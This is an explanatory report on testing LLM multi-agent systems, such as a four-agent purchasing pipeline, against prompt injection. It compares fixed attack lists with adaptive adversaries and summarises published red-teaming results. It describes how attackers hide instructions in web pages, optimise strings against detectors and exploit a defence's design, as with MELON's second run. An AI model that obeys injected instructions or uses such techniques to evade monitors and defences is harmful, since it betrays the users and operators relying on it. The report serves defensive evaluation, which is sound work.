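# Adaptive Adversaries in Security Tests of Multi-Agent Systems

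## Multi-agent systems, their security protocols and the attackers they face

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages, delegate tasks and use tools to do a job together. Each agent is a language model inside software that lets it take actions such as opening a web page, querying a database or sending money. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) characterises these systems by communication between agents, shared persistent memory, and delegated authority over tools. A system's security protocol is the set of rules and mechanisms that determine which messages, members and actions the system accepts.

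The difference between static attacks and adaptive adversaries matters for testing these systems. In a static attack, the attacker prepares the attack in advance and does not change it, whatever happens. An adaptive adversary chooses its next action based on the results of earlier ones. It makes a series of attempts, called a campaign, and carries what it learns from each attempt to the next.

### A purchasing system

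Suppose a company buys its office supplies through four agents: a coordinator, a reader, a checker and a payment agent. An employee asks for forty desk chairs within the month, for at most 6,000 euros. The coordinator splits the request into tasks and asks the reader for offers. The reader opens suppliers' web pages and reports prices, delivery dates and account numbers. The coordinator forwards the report to the checker, which compares each offer with the company's budget rules and its register of approved suppliers. The coordinator then picks an offer that passed and sends an order to the payment agent, the only agent with a tool for moving money.

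| Member | What it reads | Tools | Accepts messages from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The employee's request, members' reports | None beyond messaging | Employee, all members |
| Reader | Suppliers' web pages | Web browser | Coordinator |
| Checker | Offers, budget rules, supplier register | Look-ups in the register | Coordinator |
| Payment agent | Orders | Bank transfer | Coordinator |

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) similarly describes a system, in symbols, as a set of agents {a₁, …, aₙ}. Each agent aᵢ has a role rᵢ, a set of permitted tools Tᵢ and a trust boundary Bᵢ that lists the agents allowed to send it messages. Together the boundaries determine the topology, which is who can send messages or delegate work to whom. In the purchasing system the topology is a star, so text from a supplier's page reaches the payment agent only if the coordinator passes it on.

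Researchers have built systems similar to this one. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) describes a conversational payment agent that works with a supervisor, a routing agent and an agent that summarises the process. The system completed payments end to end, but only in a simulated environment.

### Prompt injection and the attack success rate

The reader has to read text that strangers wrote. A dishonest supplier can hide instructions in a product page, and a language model has no reliable way to tell instructions from the data around them. Hiding instructions in content an agent reads, to make it act for the attacker, is called prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to train agents against prompt injection, contrasts it with jailbreaking, where the user is the attacker and refusing the request is enough to stop the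 attack. The reader cannot refuse the whole page because it needs the price of the chairs, so it must ignore the hidden instructions and still use the rest.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) traces the problem to an inverted order of trust. An agent should give the developer's instructions the highest priority, followed by the operator's, the user's, and finally any text from its environment, but most implementations treat text from the environment as if it had authority. Passing the text through several agents makes this worse. An instruction on a supplier's page is plainly outside content, but once the reader agent has paraphrased it in a report, the coordinator receives it as a message from a trusted member of the system.

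The usual measure of such attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that reach their goal. Let Φᵢ be 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task in run i and 0 if it did not. Over N attacked runs,

ASR = (Φ₁ + Φ₂ + … + Φ_N) / N.

A payment agent that rejects every order has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero but is useless, so He and colleagues also report the share of attacked runs in which the agent still finishes the user's task. ASR also counts each attack separately, so it doesn't measure how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. ASR@k measures this as the share of campaigns with at least one success in k attempts.

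### Where the security protocols sit

Message authentication establishes who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. If the coordinator signs its orders with a cryptographic key, the payment agent can reject orders from anyone else. Agents from different companies also need authentication when they interact. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes a card that describes it. In a piece on version 1.0 of A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation warns that an unsigned card is only "a suggestion" because the agent that fetches it cannot be sure who published it.

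A message can carry a valid signature even if an attacker has manipulated the reasoning behind it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed mandates to authorise purchases. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) reports a red-team exercise against AP2 in which instructions in product descriptions changed how the agent ranked the products, before any mandate existed. The cryptography then worked as designed, but it authorised a purchase the user had not intended.

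Agreement among members spreads a decision over several agents. The company could run three checkers and accept an offer only when two approve it. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) studies an attacker that controls one or more members whose answers a manager agent combines, and lets those members collude. Under a two-out-of-three rule, two colluding checkers decide every vote. (Cryptographers speak of adaptive corruption when the attacker chooses which members to take over while the protocol is running.)

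Detectors and trust scores treat suspicion as a matter of degree. A detector is a program or model that reads pages, messages or actions and flags those that look like attacks. A trust score is a number, usually updated from a member's record, that sets how much weight the member's answers carry. If the checker's score falls, its approval counts for less. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) writes the system's final response as r* = G(r₁, …, r_K), where r₁ to r_K are the active agents' answers and G is a rule that takes trust into account when combining them.

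Tool permissions are the crudest of these mechanisms. The bank-transfer tool can refuse any account outside the supplier register and any sum above a cap, regardless of how text on a web page has influenced the payment agent. Permissions don't prevent harm within the rules, such as buying forty overpriced chairs from an approved supplier.

None of these mechanisms can replace the others. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, including memory, tool use and coordination between agents, and argues that a defence which reads only one layer's data gives no protection against an attack whose harmful content appears only in another. The proof is that the defence receives the same input whether or not the attack is present. This result nearly follows from the definitions, and real attacks often leave traces in several layers. But it does apply to a common mistake, which is to put a strong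 filter on web pages and assume that it also protects the messages between agents.

### Five settings that define an attacker

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that every defence come with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment could disprove the claim that the defence works. For an attacker that learns, "capabilities" is too broad and should be split into entry point, feedback (what the attacker sees afterwards) and budget. Together with the attacker's goal and its knowledge of the defence, that makes five settings.

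The attacker's goal determines what counts as a successful attack. A fraudulent supplier may want a transfer to its own account or only a place at the top of the shortlist, while a rival may only need purchasing to stop. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* counts any incorrect final solution as a success for the attacker. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) requires particular unauthorised tool calls, confirmed by checking the state of the simulated environment afterwards. Success rates from two such tests are not comparable, because the first attacker can succeed in many more ways.

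An attacker can plant hostile text in outside content that an agent reads, alter messages in transit, or compromise an agent inside the system. *ACIArena* (2026), a test suite for attacks that spread from agent to agent, covers all three. In the purchasing system, the attacker could doctor a product page, tamper with a report between the reader and the coordinator, or control the checker. Signatures stop the tampering but do little against the other two attacks.

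*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* distinguishes an attacker's access to the model from its knowledge of the task. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Either attacker may or may not know what the user will ask.

Feedback is what the attacker observes after an attempt, and it limits what the attacker can learn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an attacker with full access to the model's internals, one that sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and one that sees only the final output. In a multi-agent system, the attacker also sees only part of the system. The attacker in *Evo-Attacker* (2026) controls the tool channel of a single agent, so it sees every tool request and result but no messages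 between agents. A dishonest supplier sees far less, because it learns only whether an order arrives some days later and gets no explanation. A compromised checker sees every offer and may learn within seconds how the coordinator responded to its verdict.

The budget is the attempts, computation and time a campaign may use. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG, an automated attack that optimises a short string of text against a model, takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a string of 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A supplier that needs a real purchase request for every attempt will never get near that number. *Evo-Attacker* also limits how many tool results the attacker may change within one run, to avoid triggering a detector. Nasr and colleagues grant the attacker ample computation because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how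 much computation it takes to break. That is reasonable when the defence's makers claim robustness. The purchasing company may instead want to know how many failed frauds it will see before one succeeds, which requires a test with a realistic budget.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

*PIPETTE* (He et al.) distinguishes two uses of the word "adaptive". Machine-learning researchers have applied it to attackers that know about the defence. Security researchers apply it to attackers that refine an attack by repeatedly interacting with the target. The paper calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

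From here on, an adaptive adversary is an attacker that learns from results. A defence-aware attacker is one that knows how the defence works, and studies that test only this knowledge are also labelled defence-aware. An attacker can have either property without the other. For example, a fraudster who has read the detector's documentation and publishes a single product page is defence-aware but static, while one who knows nothing about the detector but rewrites the page after every lost order is adaptive without being defence-aware.

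Published tests often combine knowledge of the defence with repeated attempts. Nasr and colleagues chose attacks to suit each defence and also ran them in a loop that used the results of earlier tries. They broke 12 defences, most with an ASR above 90%, but the combined result does not show how much of that success came from knowledge and how much from repetition. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* uses 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes into the system, including texts that failed in early rounds and that the researchers then modified to get past the target's safeguards. They adapted the collection while making it, but replaying it unchanged against a new defence is a static attack.

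### From Kerckhoffs to the image classifiers

The demand that tests assume a knowledgeable attacker comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not require secrecy and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble, so only the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later stated the principle as "the enemy knows the system".

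Carlini and colleagues applied the principle to machine learning in 2019 and set two conditions for anything a defender still keeps secret. It must be easy to replace after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. The coordinator's signing key meets both conditions. A detector's exact threshold probably fails the second, since an attacker with enough tries can search for the point where flagging begins.

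By then researchers had learned the principle from failed defenses against adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting such images and evaded all of them. One method trained the classifier to put manipulated images in an extra category. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack algorithm at the defended classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only about 10% larger.

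A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference. Attacks on image classifiers usually follow the gradient, which measures how each small change to the image would alter the output. Seven of the nine defences seemed strong only because they made the gradient broken or useless. This stalled the standard search but left the classifier as easy to fool as before. Using substitutes for the missing gradient, Athalye and colleagues broke six of these seven defences completely and the other in part.

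In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimated that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence being tested, rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had come with such a test. Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence without rethinking it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

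In the terms defined above, these tests used defence-aware attackers. The attack programs improved their images step by step, but they worked on the researchers' own copy of the model, where a failed attempt had almost no consequences and no defender was watching. The researchers did most of the learning from failure that Tramèr and colleagues describe, by forming a hypothesis about a defence, trying an attack and revising it. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defences usually present only the final, successful attack and leave out the failures that led to it. In the purchasing system, such failures would happen during the attack itself, as orders that fell through or pages that a detector flagged, and the company would have a chance to notice them.

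## Why tests with fixed attacks understate risk

Suppose the purchasing company tests its agents with 200 doctored product pages. The reader opens each page once, two pages lead to an order with the wrong supplier, and the company records an ASR of 1%. At least two situations could produce this result. Language models answer somewhat at random, so every page may have a 1% chance of working each time the reader opens it. Alternatively, two pages may always work and the other 198 never. In the first case, a dishonest supplier has only a 1% chance on each new attempt, however many it has already made. In the second, it finds a working page after 67 attempts on average if it tries the pages in random order, and it can then reuse that page and succeed every time.

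### The average and the best

Let s(a) be the probability that an attack a succeeds when the attacker uses it once. A static test on a list of attacks a₁, …, aₙ estimates their average:

S = (s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n.

A supplier doesn't draw its page at random from somebody else's list, though. It picks whatever it thinks will work, and it can pick again after seeing what happened. Call a rule for making these choices a strategy π, and let Π(B) be the set of strategies that fit within a budget B. The risk at that budget is the best success that any of them can reach:

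R(B) = max over π in Π(B) of P(π succeeds at least once).

Using the best attack on the list once is already a strategy in Π(B). Therefore

R(B) ≥ max(s(a₁), …, s(aₙ)) ≥ S.

The gap closes only if all the listed attacks work equally well and no other attack, or series of attempts, works better. (The inequality assumes that the attacker can actually carry out the attacks on the list. A test that grants access no supplier has can overstate the risk.)

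This definition does not involve learning. If some page always fools the reader, "publish that page" counts towards the maximum as a strategy that always succeeds, even if nobody has thought of the page yet. R(B) is therefore a worst case, in the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle. A real supplier has to find the page, and its failed attempts help it decide where to look next. A test with an adaptive adversary measures what one particular attacker achieved, so it also gives only a lower bound on R(B), though usually a much higher one than the static test gives.

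The gap is probably wider with several agents, because the attacker can also choose where to attack. A fixed list of product pages tests attacks on the reader, but not a compromised checker or a tampered report. Chu, who surveyed 116 papers on agent security, also found no benchmark for attacks whose effect builds up across sessions, such as a corrupted memory that changes an agent's behaviour weeks later. Most experiments measuring the gap were on single agents, so the inequality carries over to the purchasing system but the percentages may not.

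### Defences fitted to the test

Static tests also understate risk because defenders can see the attacks in advance. Many known prompt injections are in public collections. A team that builds a detector may train it on one of these collections, adjust it until few attacks get through, and then report the ASR on the same collection or a similar one. Statisticians call this a training error, and it is nearly always lower than the error on new cases. An ordinary image classifier can tolerate some of this gap because new photographs will resemble old ones, but an attacker deliberately looks for attacks that the collection left out.

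Nasr and colleagues observe that defences with a near-zero ASR on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their sample includes three defences that train the model on examples of attacks. An attack program trained with reinforcement learning reached a 100% ASR against two of them, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, the second of which is meant to stop jailbreaks. The developers of the third, MetaSecAlign, report an ASR of 2% on a static benchmark, but an automated search for better attack texts raised it to 96%.

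The US government has measured the same effect. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It describes tests in AgentDojo, a public framework with four simulated workplaces in which an agent handles tasks such as email, travel and banking. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random part of the user tasks in one workplace and testing them on the rest. The strongest old attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces.

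These attacks were static when CAISI measured them, since nobody changed them during the test. The difference of 70 percentage points therefore shows how outdated the old list was for this model, not how much an attacker gains by learning during a campaign. Because the attacks were tested on separate tasks, the difference can't be explained by the red-teamers fitting their wording to particular tasks.

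A fixed list of attacks can also look weak when the target changes, even if every attack on it has succeeded before. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other language models over many rounds and kept the messages from 62 successful attacks. When they replayed the messages against the model on which the attack had first succeeded, it worked again in 67.2% of trials, compared with 11.8% against two other models.

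Whether an attack works on a new model depends partly on which model it was first used to beat. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much easier target, worked on Opus 4.5. A tester who runs attacks collected from weak models against a strong one will therefore get a reassuring result whether or not the strong model is safe.

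### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues published the broadest comparison of static and adaptive results in October 2025. The 12 defences they tested fall into four groups: prompts that remind the model what to trust, extra training, separate detectors, and checks that rely on something the attacker doesn't know. They chose attacks on each defence from four families: gradient methods, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming. All four involve proposing an attack, scoring it and revising it. The human red-teaming took place in an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

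Three of the defences work by prompting, and Nasr and colleagues tested two of them on AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. For both, the attack success rate was as low as 1% with AgentDojo's static attacks and above 95% with the search attack. The third, RPO, adds an optimised prompt meant to stop jailbreaks, and a reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time on a separate benchmark. The detector PIGuard did best, with an attack success rate of 71%. The results depend heavily on the underlying model, as the figures for two models show.

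| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

The static and search columns measure slightly different things. The static figure comes from a single attack template that AgentDojo supplies. The search figure is the share of scenarios in which the search found a working text within 800 queries, which makes it an ASR@800. Some of the gap must come from repeated attempts alone, and the table doesn't show how much. However, the search seldom needed all 800 queries. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and the model.

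Static tests also can't separate good defences from useless ones when their attacks fail even without a defence, as the GPT-5 Mini columns show. The template never worked on this model, with or without a defence. A developer who ran the static test with PromptGuard in front of GPT-5 Mini would see a 0% success rate and might credit the detector, although the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios both with and without it. CAISI's later post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* names models' growing robustness to known static attacks as a key challenge for benchmarking.

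A test with fixed attacks can also hide a defence's real benefits. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences make the model no more robust than it is undefended. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini don't quite fit this, since the search attack succeeds 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% without it. A test with fixed attacks could not have shown this difference, though part of it may be noise, because they ran the search once per scenario and warn that runs vary a lot.

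With PIGuard, the agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 74% undefended. PIGuard's better result against attacks may therefore be partly due to its blocking more of everything.

Nasr and colleagues could compare the search with human competitors on 29 scenarios. The search broke 69% of them within its 800 queries. The humans broke all of them, counting a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. This count favors the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on a scenario and the search had one run. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best reached 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Still, the collective figure is the closer match to R(B), because a company with many dishonest suppliers has to worry about the cleverest of them.

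The average success rate over all human attempts gives a very different impression. In one challenge, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode with a defence called MELON, compared with 11.1% without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was higher with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). These averages depend on the attackers as well as the target. The higher rate with PromptGuard more likely came from different people attacking the two versions, or the same people putting in different amounts of effort, than from the detector helping the attackers.

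The larger competition showed the same pattern. Dziemian and colleagues found that the ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, about 12,000 attempts were enough to make Opus 4.5 carry out 13 of the competition's 37 harmful behaviours at least once, while Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out all 37.

### What knowledge of the defence adds

MELON is the only defence for which Nasr and colleagues report the search both with and without knowledge of the defence. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the returned content rather than the user's request, so MELON raises an alarm. The defence relies on the attacker not knowing about the second run.

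On Llama-3.3 70B, the static template had an attack success rate of 23% against MELON. The search reached 76% without any information about the defence, because it found texts by chance that affected only the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search a full description of MELON, it quickly found attacks designed to make the agent behave differently in the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%.

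The 53-point increase can't all be credited to feedback, because the search also had many more attempts and a capable language model to write them. Knowledge of MELON added 19 points, but it might have added more if the attacker hadn't already been succeeding three times out of four. No test gave an attacker full knowledge of MELON and a single attempt, so the effect of knowledge by itself is unknown.

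Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the attacker's knowledge. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The attacker added a string to the hidden instruction and optimised that string with full access to the weights of the agent and of any detector. The attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against each defence. Injections without the optimised string had succeeded only 9% of the time against the Llama agent with no defence.

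For two of the defences, Zhan and colleagues also tried strings that they had optimised without the defence in view. One of these, perplexity filtering, blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, which catches the gibberish that such optimisation tends to produce. Against it, the ASR on Vicuna was 24% for strings that ignored the filter and 76% for strings that took it into account. The other defence paraphrases outside content before the agent reads it. Here the ASR on Vicuna went from 53% to 79%, and on Llama from 8% to 54%. Both sets of strings came out of long optimisation, so most of the difference should be due to knowledge of the defence. (Not all of it, perhaps, because the optimisation method changed together with the goal.)

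These attackers are defence-aware but learn nothing from the live agent, which receives only the finished text. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the test uses only 100 cases, grants access that few real attackers have, and never combines defences. The strings steer only the agent's first action, so when a theft required the agent to fetch data and then send it away, they helped little with the second step.

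### Repetition, luck and learning

An attacker that keeps trying will succeed more often than one that tries once, even if it learns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifteen independent attempts has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition alone would therefore produce a rise from 1% to 14% over fifteen rounds, without any adaptation by the attacker.

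CAISI measured the effect of repetition by repeating attacks for five malicious tasks 25 times each. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 57% to 80%, although the attacker learned nothing between attempts. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts nearly 100% for p = 57% and k = 25. This prediction is too high because 57% is an average over cases that differ greatly. Where the attack almost never works, it will usually fail all 25 times, and where it nearly always works, repetition can add little.

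This failure always makes the formula's prediction too high. As a function of p, the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k bends downwards, so a mix of easy and hard cases has a lower ASR@k than the formula predicts from their average p. If each case has a constant p, the formula therefore gives the highest ASR@k that luck alone can produce. If a campaign exceeds that value, its attempts must have improved along the way.

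Jain and colleagues' results can be compared with this ceiling. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios, such as drafting replies to support tickets or assessing a vendor. They ran five battles for each scenario and attacker-defender pair, 945 in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds, and the battle ended at its first success. It kept a record of its earlier messages, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

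| Successful by round | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A test that stopped after round one would report an ASR of 0–1%, but by round fifteen the ASR is 7.9–16.8% and still rising. The totals are not enough to tell whether the attackers learned. In round one they won 3 of 945 battles, or 0.32%. At that rate, the formula gives a ceiling of 4.7% after fifteen rounds without learning, well below the observed 11.4%. But with only three successes, the true rate could also be about 0.9%, which would put the ceiling at 13%.

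In rounds two and three the attackers won 32 battles, about 1.7% of the remaining battles per round, or five times the rate of round one. A constant chance of success per round would not produce that increase, so something changed once the attacker had seen a first reply. The round-one rate may be too low, though, because Jain and colleagues obtained it by cutting off battles that were meant to last fifteen rounds. An attacker with only one attempt might have opened with something stronger.

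Better evidence comes from a control experiment that removed the attackers' memory. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without this history won none of 36. Both had the same limit of 15 attempts, so repetition can't explain the difference, and chance is very unlikely to.

The result may not generalize widely, because it comes from only three scenarios and Opus 4.6 carried out 11 of the 13 successful attacks. GPT-5.4 won only two of its 18 battles even with memory, so the benefit may depend on how well the attacking model uses what it observes. Two of the 13 successes are also doubtful, because the defender had approved code that the attacker had repaired, but excluding them still leaves 11 successes against 0.

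The control also doesn't show which part of the memory helped. A model that can't see its earlier attempts may write much the same message fifteen times. Showing it those attempts, without the defender's replies, might already help it try something different. The supplier could get this benefit of variety without any feedback from the purchasing company. Separating the effect of variety from that of feedback would require a third group of attackers that see only their own earlier messages.

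Learning is less visible in the human competition of Dziemian and colleagues. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, whereas the curve should have kept getting steeper if participants had steadily improved. Some curves did bend upwards, and for two models this coincided with the discovery of attack templates that worked in many scenarios. But the totals could easily hide individual improvement, because participants could switch freely between models and scenarios and may have moved on to harder ones after beating the easy ones.

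The choice of attacker matters at least as much as the number of rounds. In the battles run by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 won 53 of 315 as the attacker, while GPT-5.4 won 17 of 315 against the same defenders in the same scenarios. If the experiment had used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker, it would have reported an ASR of about 5% at round fifteen, which would be far too low even though the test was adaptive.

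### What fixed tests are good for

Static tests are still useful. A high ASR on a fixed list, such as the 30% for undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, is enough to show that a system is vulnerable. A fixed list also takes few resources to run and stays the same every time, so it can reveal changes in the system. If the purchasing company updates the model behind its reader and the ASR on last month's list jumps from 2% to 10%, the update has probably made the reader more vulnerable. Adaptive tests are poorly suited to detecting such changes because their results vary from run to run with the attacker's luck.

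Many attackers are not adaptive. Some suppliers will copy an injection from a website, try it once and give up. The ASR on a list of public attacks is a fair estimate of the risk they pose. Despite their criticism, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

A harder objection is that adaptive tests overstate the practical risk because they give the attacker too much. Dziemian and colleagues agree as far as their own test goes. Their participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew the exact action that the agent had to take, so the paper calls its figures an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn. (The bound can only concern attackers no more capable than the participants.)

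Whether a test allows too many attempts depends on how easily a real attacker could make them. The search typically took 14 queries against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even that many could mean a year of failed offers for a supplier that needs a real purchase request each time, though a supplier that can practice elsewhere could make them with almost no effort.

The complaint is stronger when it concerns feedback. Nasr and colleagues' search received the detector's confidence score after every query, Jain and colleagues' attackers read the defender's full reply, and Zhan and colleagues' attackers had the model's weights. The dishonest supplier learns only days later that no order came. It could try to make up for this by renting the model it believes the company uses and practising on it. The replay experiment suggests that attacks developed this way would often work if the guess is right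 (67.2%) and seldom if it is wrong (11.8%), although the company's own prompts and detectors would lower the first figure.

The size of the gap also depends on the defence. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before it reads any outside content, because injected text cannot change that plan and the attack would fail in most of their scenarios whatever the attacker tried. Such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. The bank-transfer tool in the purchasing system has a similar property. If it refuses every account outside the supplier register, no text on a product page can cause a transfer to an unregistered account, so a 0% success rate for that goal in a static test is good evidence that adaptive attacks would fail too. The same 0% would be much weaker evidence if the attacker's goal were a place at the top of the shortlist, because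 the language models decide that placement.

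## Agreement protocols when the attacker chooses its victims during the run

The gaps between fixed and adaptive attacks reported so far were measured in experiments, and their size depends on who did the attacking. When the members of a system reach a decision by voting or exchanging messages, cryptographers can prove how large the gap is. The attacker in these proofs takes over members instead of rewriting web pages. The proofs compare an attacker that must choose its victims before the protocol starts with one that can choose them during the run.

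Suppose the purchasing company joins a marketplace where 1,000 checkers, run by different firms, review offers. For each order, the marketplace draws 15 checkers at random, announces the list and lets the majority decide. An attacker who wants a fraudulent offer approved can corrupt 100 of the 1,000. If it has to choose them before the draw, each seat goes to a corrupt checker with probability 0.1, and the chance of a corrupt majority is

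P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(15, k) · 0.1^k · 0.9^(15−k) ≈ 0.000034, summed over k = 8, …, 15,

or about 3 in 100,000. (The formula treats the seats as independent. The exact figure for drawing 15 different checkers is 2.7 in 100,000.) With one draw a day, a corrupt majority would come up about once a century. But if the attacker can read the list and corrupt checkers before they vote, it needs only 8 of its 100 corruptions and wins every time. A tester who corrupted 100 checkers in advance and ran 1,000 draws would very probably record an ASR of zero.

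### Four kinds of corruption

In the Byzantine agreement problem, each of n members starts with a bit, such as approve or reject, and the members exchange messages in rounds. An attacker controls up to t members and can make them send anything. Dufoulon and Pandurangan (2025), in *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary*, set two conditions for success. All honest members must finish with the same bit, and if they all started with the same bit, they must finish with that one. If the attacker can corrupt members during the run, "honest" means honest to the end. Without cryptography, agreement is possible only if t < n/3, so tolerating one corrupt checker requires at least four checkers, including the corrupt one. Abraham, Chan and colleagues (2018), in *Communication Complexity of Byzantine Agreement, Revisited*, note that the limit rises to just under half the members if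 they can sign their messages and the network delivers them on time.

In static corruption, the attacker picks its victims before the protocol starts, while in adaptive corruption it picks them during the run, based on what it has seen. In both cases, a corrupted member stays corrupt. Smith (2001), in *Multi-party Quantum Computation*, distinguishes these from a mobile adversary, which can also release members and corrupt others. Such an attacker may eventually corrupt every member, even if it never controls more than t at once.

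*Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Park, 2015) added strongly adaptive corruption, in which the attacker sees what every honest member is about to send in a round before deciding whom to corrupt, and can then change or suppress the corrupted members' messages. Abraham and colleagues give the example of an attacker that controls the routers carrying members' outgoing traffic. It can read a message, corrupt the sender and delete the message before anyone receives it.

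These attackers adapt within a single run, whereas the adaptive adversaries of the earlier sections adapt from one attempt to the next. Both gain from waiting only if they cannot predict what will happen. In a protocol without randomness, the attacker can work out the whole run beforehand, so it can do as well by choosing its victims in advance as by choosing them during the run. The marketplace draws its committee at random, so the attacker learns something by waiting for the list.

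### How waiting slows agreement down

Against static corruption, honest members can reach agreement in O(log n) rounds, meaning that the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to log n. Dufoulon and Pandurangan credit this result to a 2006 protocol by Goldwasser, Pavlov and Vaikuntanathan, which allows slightly less than a third of the members to be corrupt. Adaptive corruption is much more expensive. For four decades the best protocol against it needed on the order of t/log n rounds, and Bar-Joseph and Ben-Or proved in 1998 that none could get below the order of t/√(n log n). Dufoulon and Pandurangan narrowed the gap with a protocol that takes

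O(min{t² log n / n, t / log n}) rounds.

*Settling The Round Complexity of Byzantine Agreement Against a Full-Information, Adaptive Adversary* (Efron, 2026) then raised the lower bound to the order of t²/(n log n), which nearly matches the upper bound. If a tenth of the members are corrupt at every system size, both bounds grow like n/log n. Doubling the system then almost doubles the number of rounds under adaptive corruption, but adds only a constant number under static corruption.

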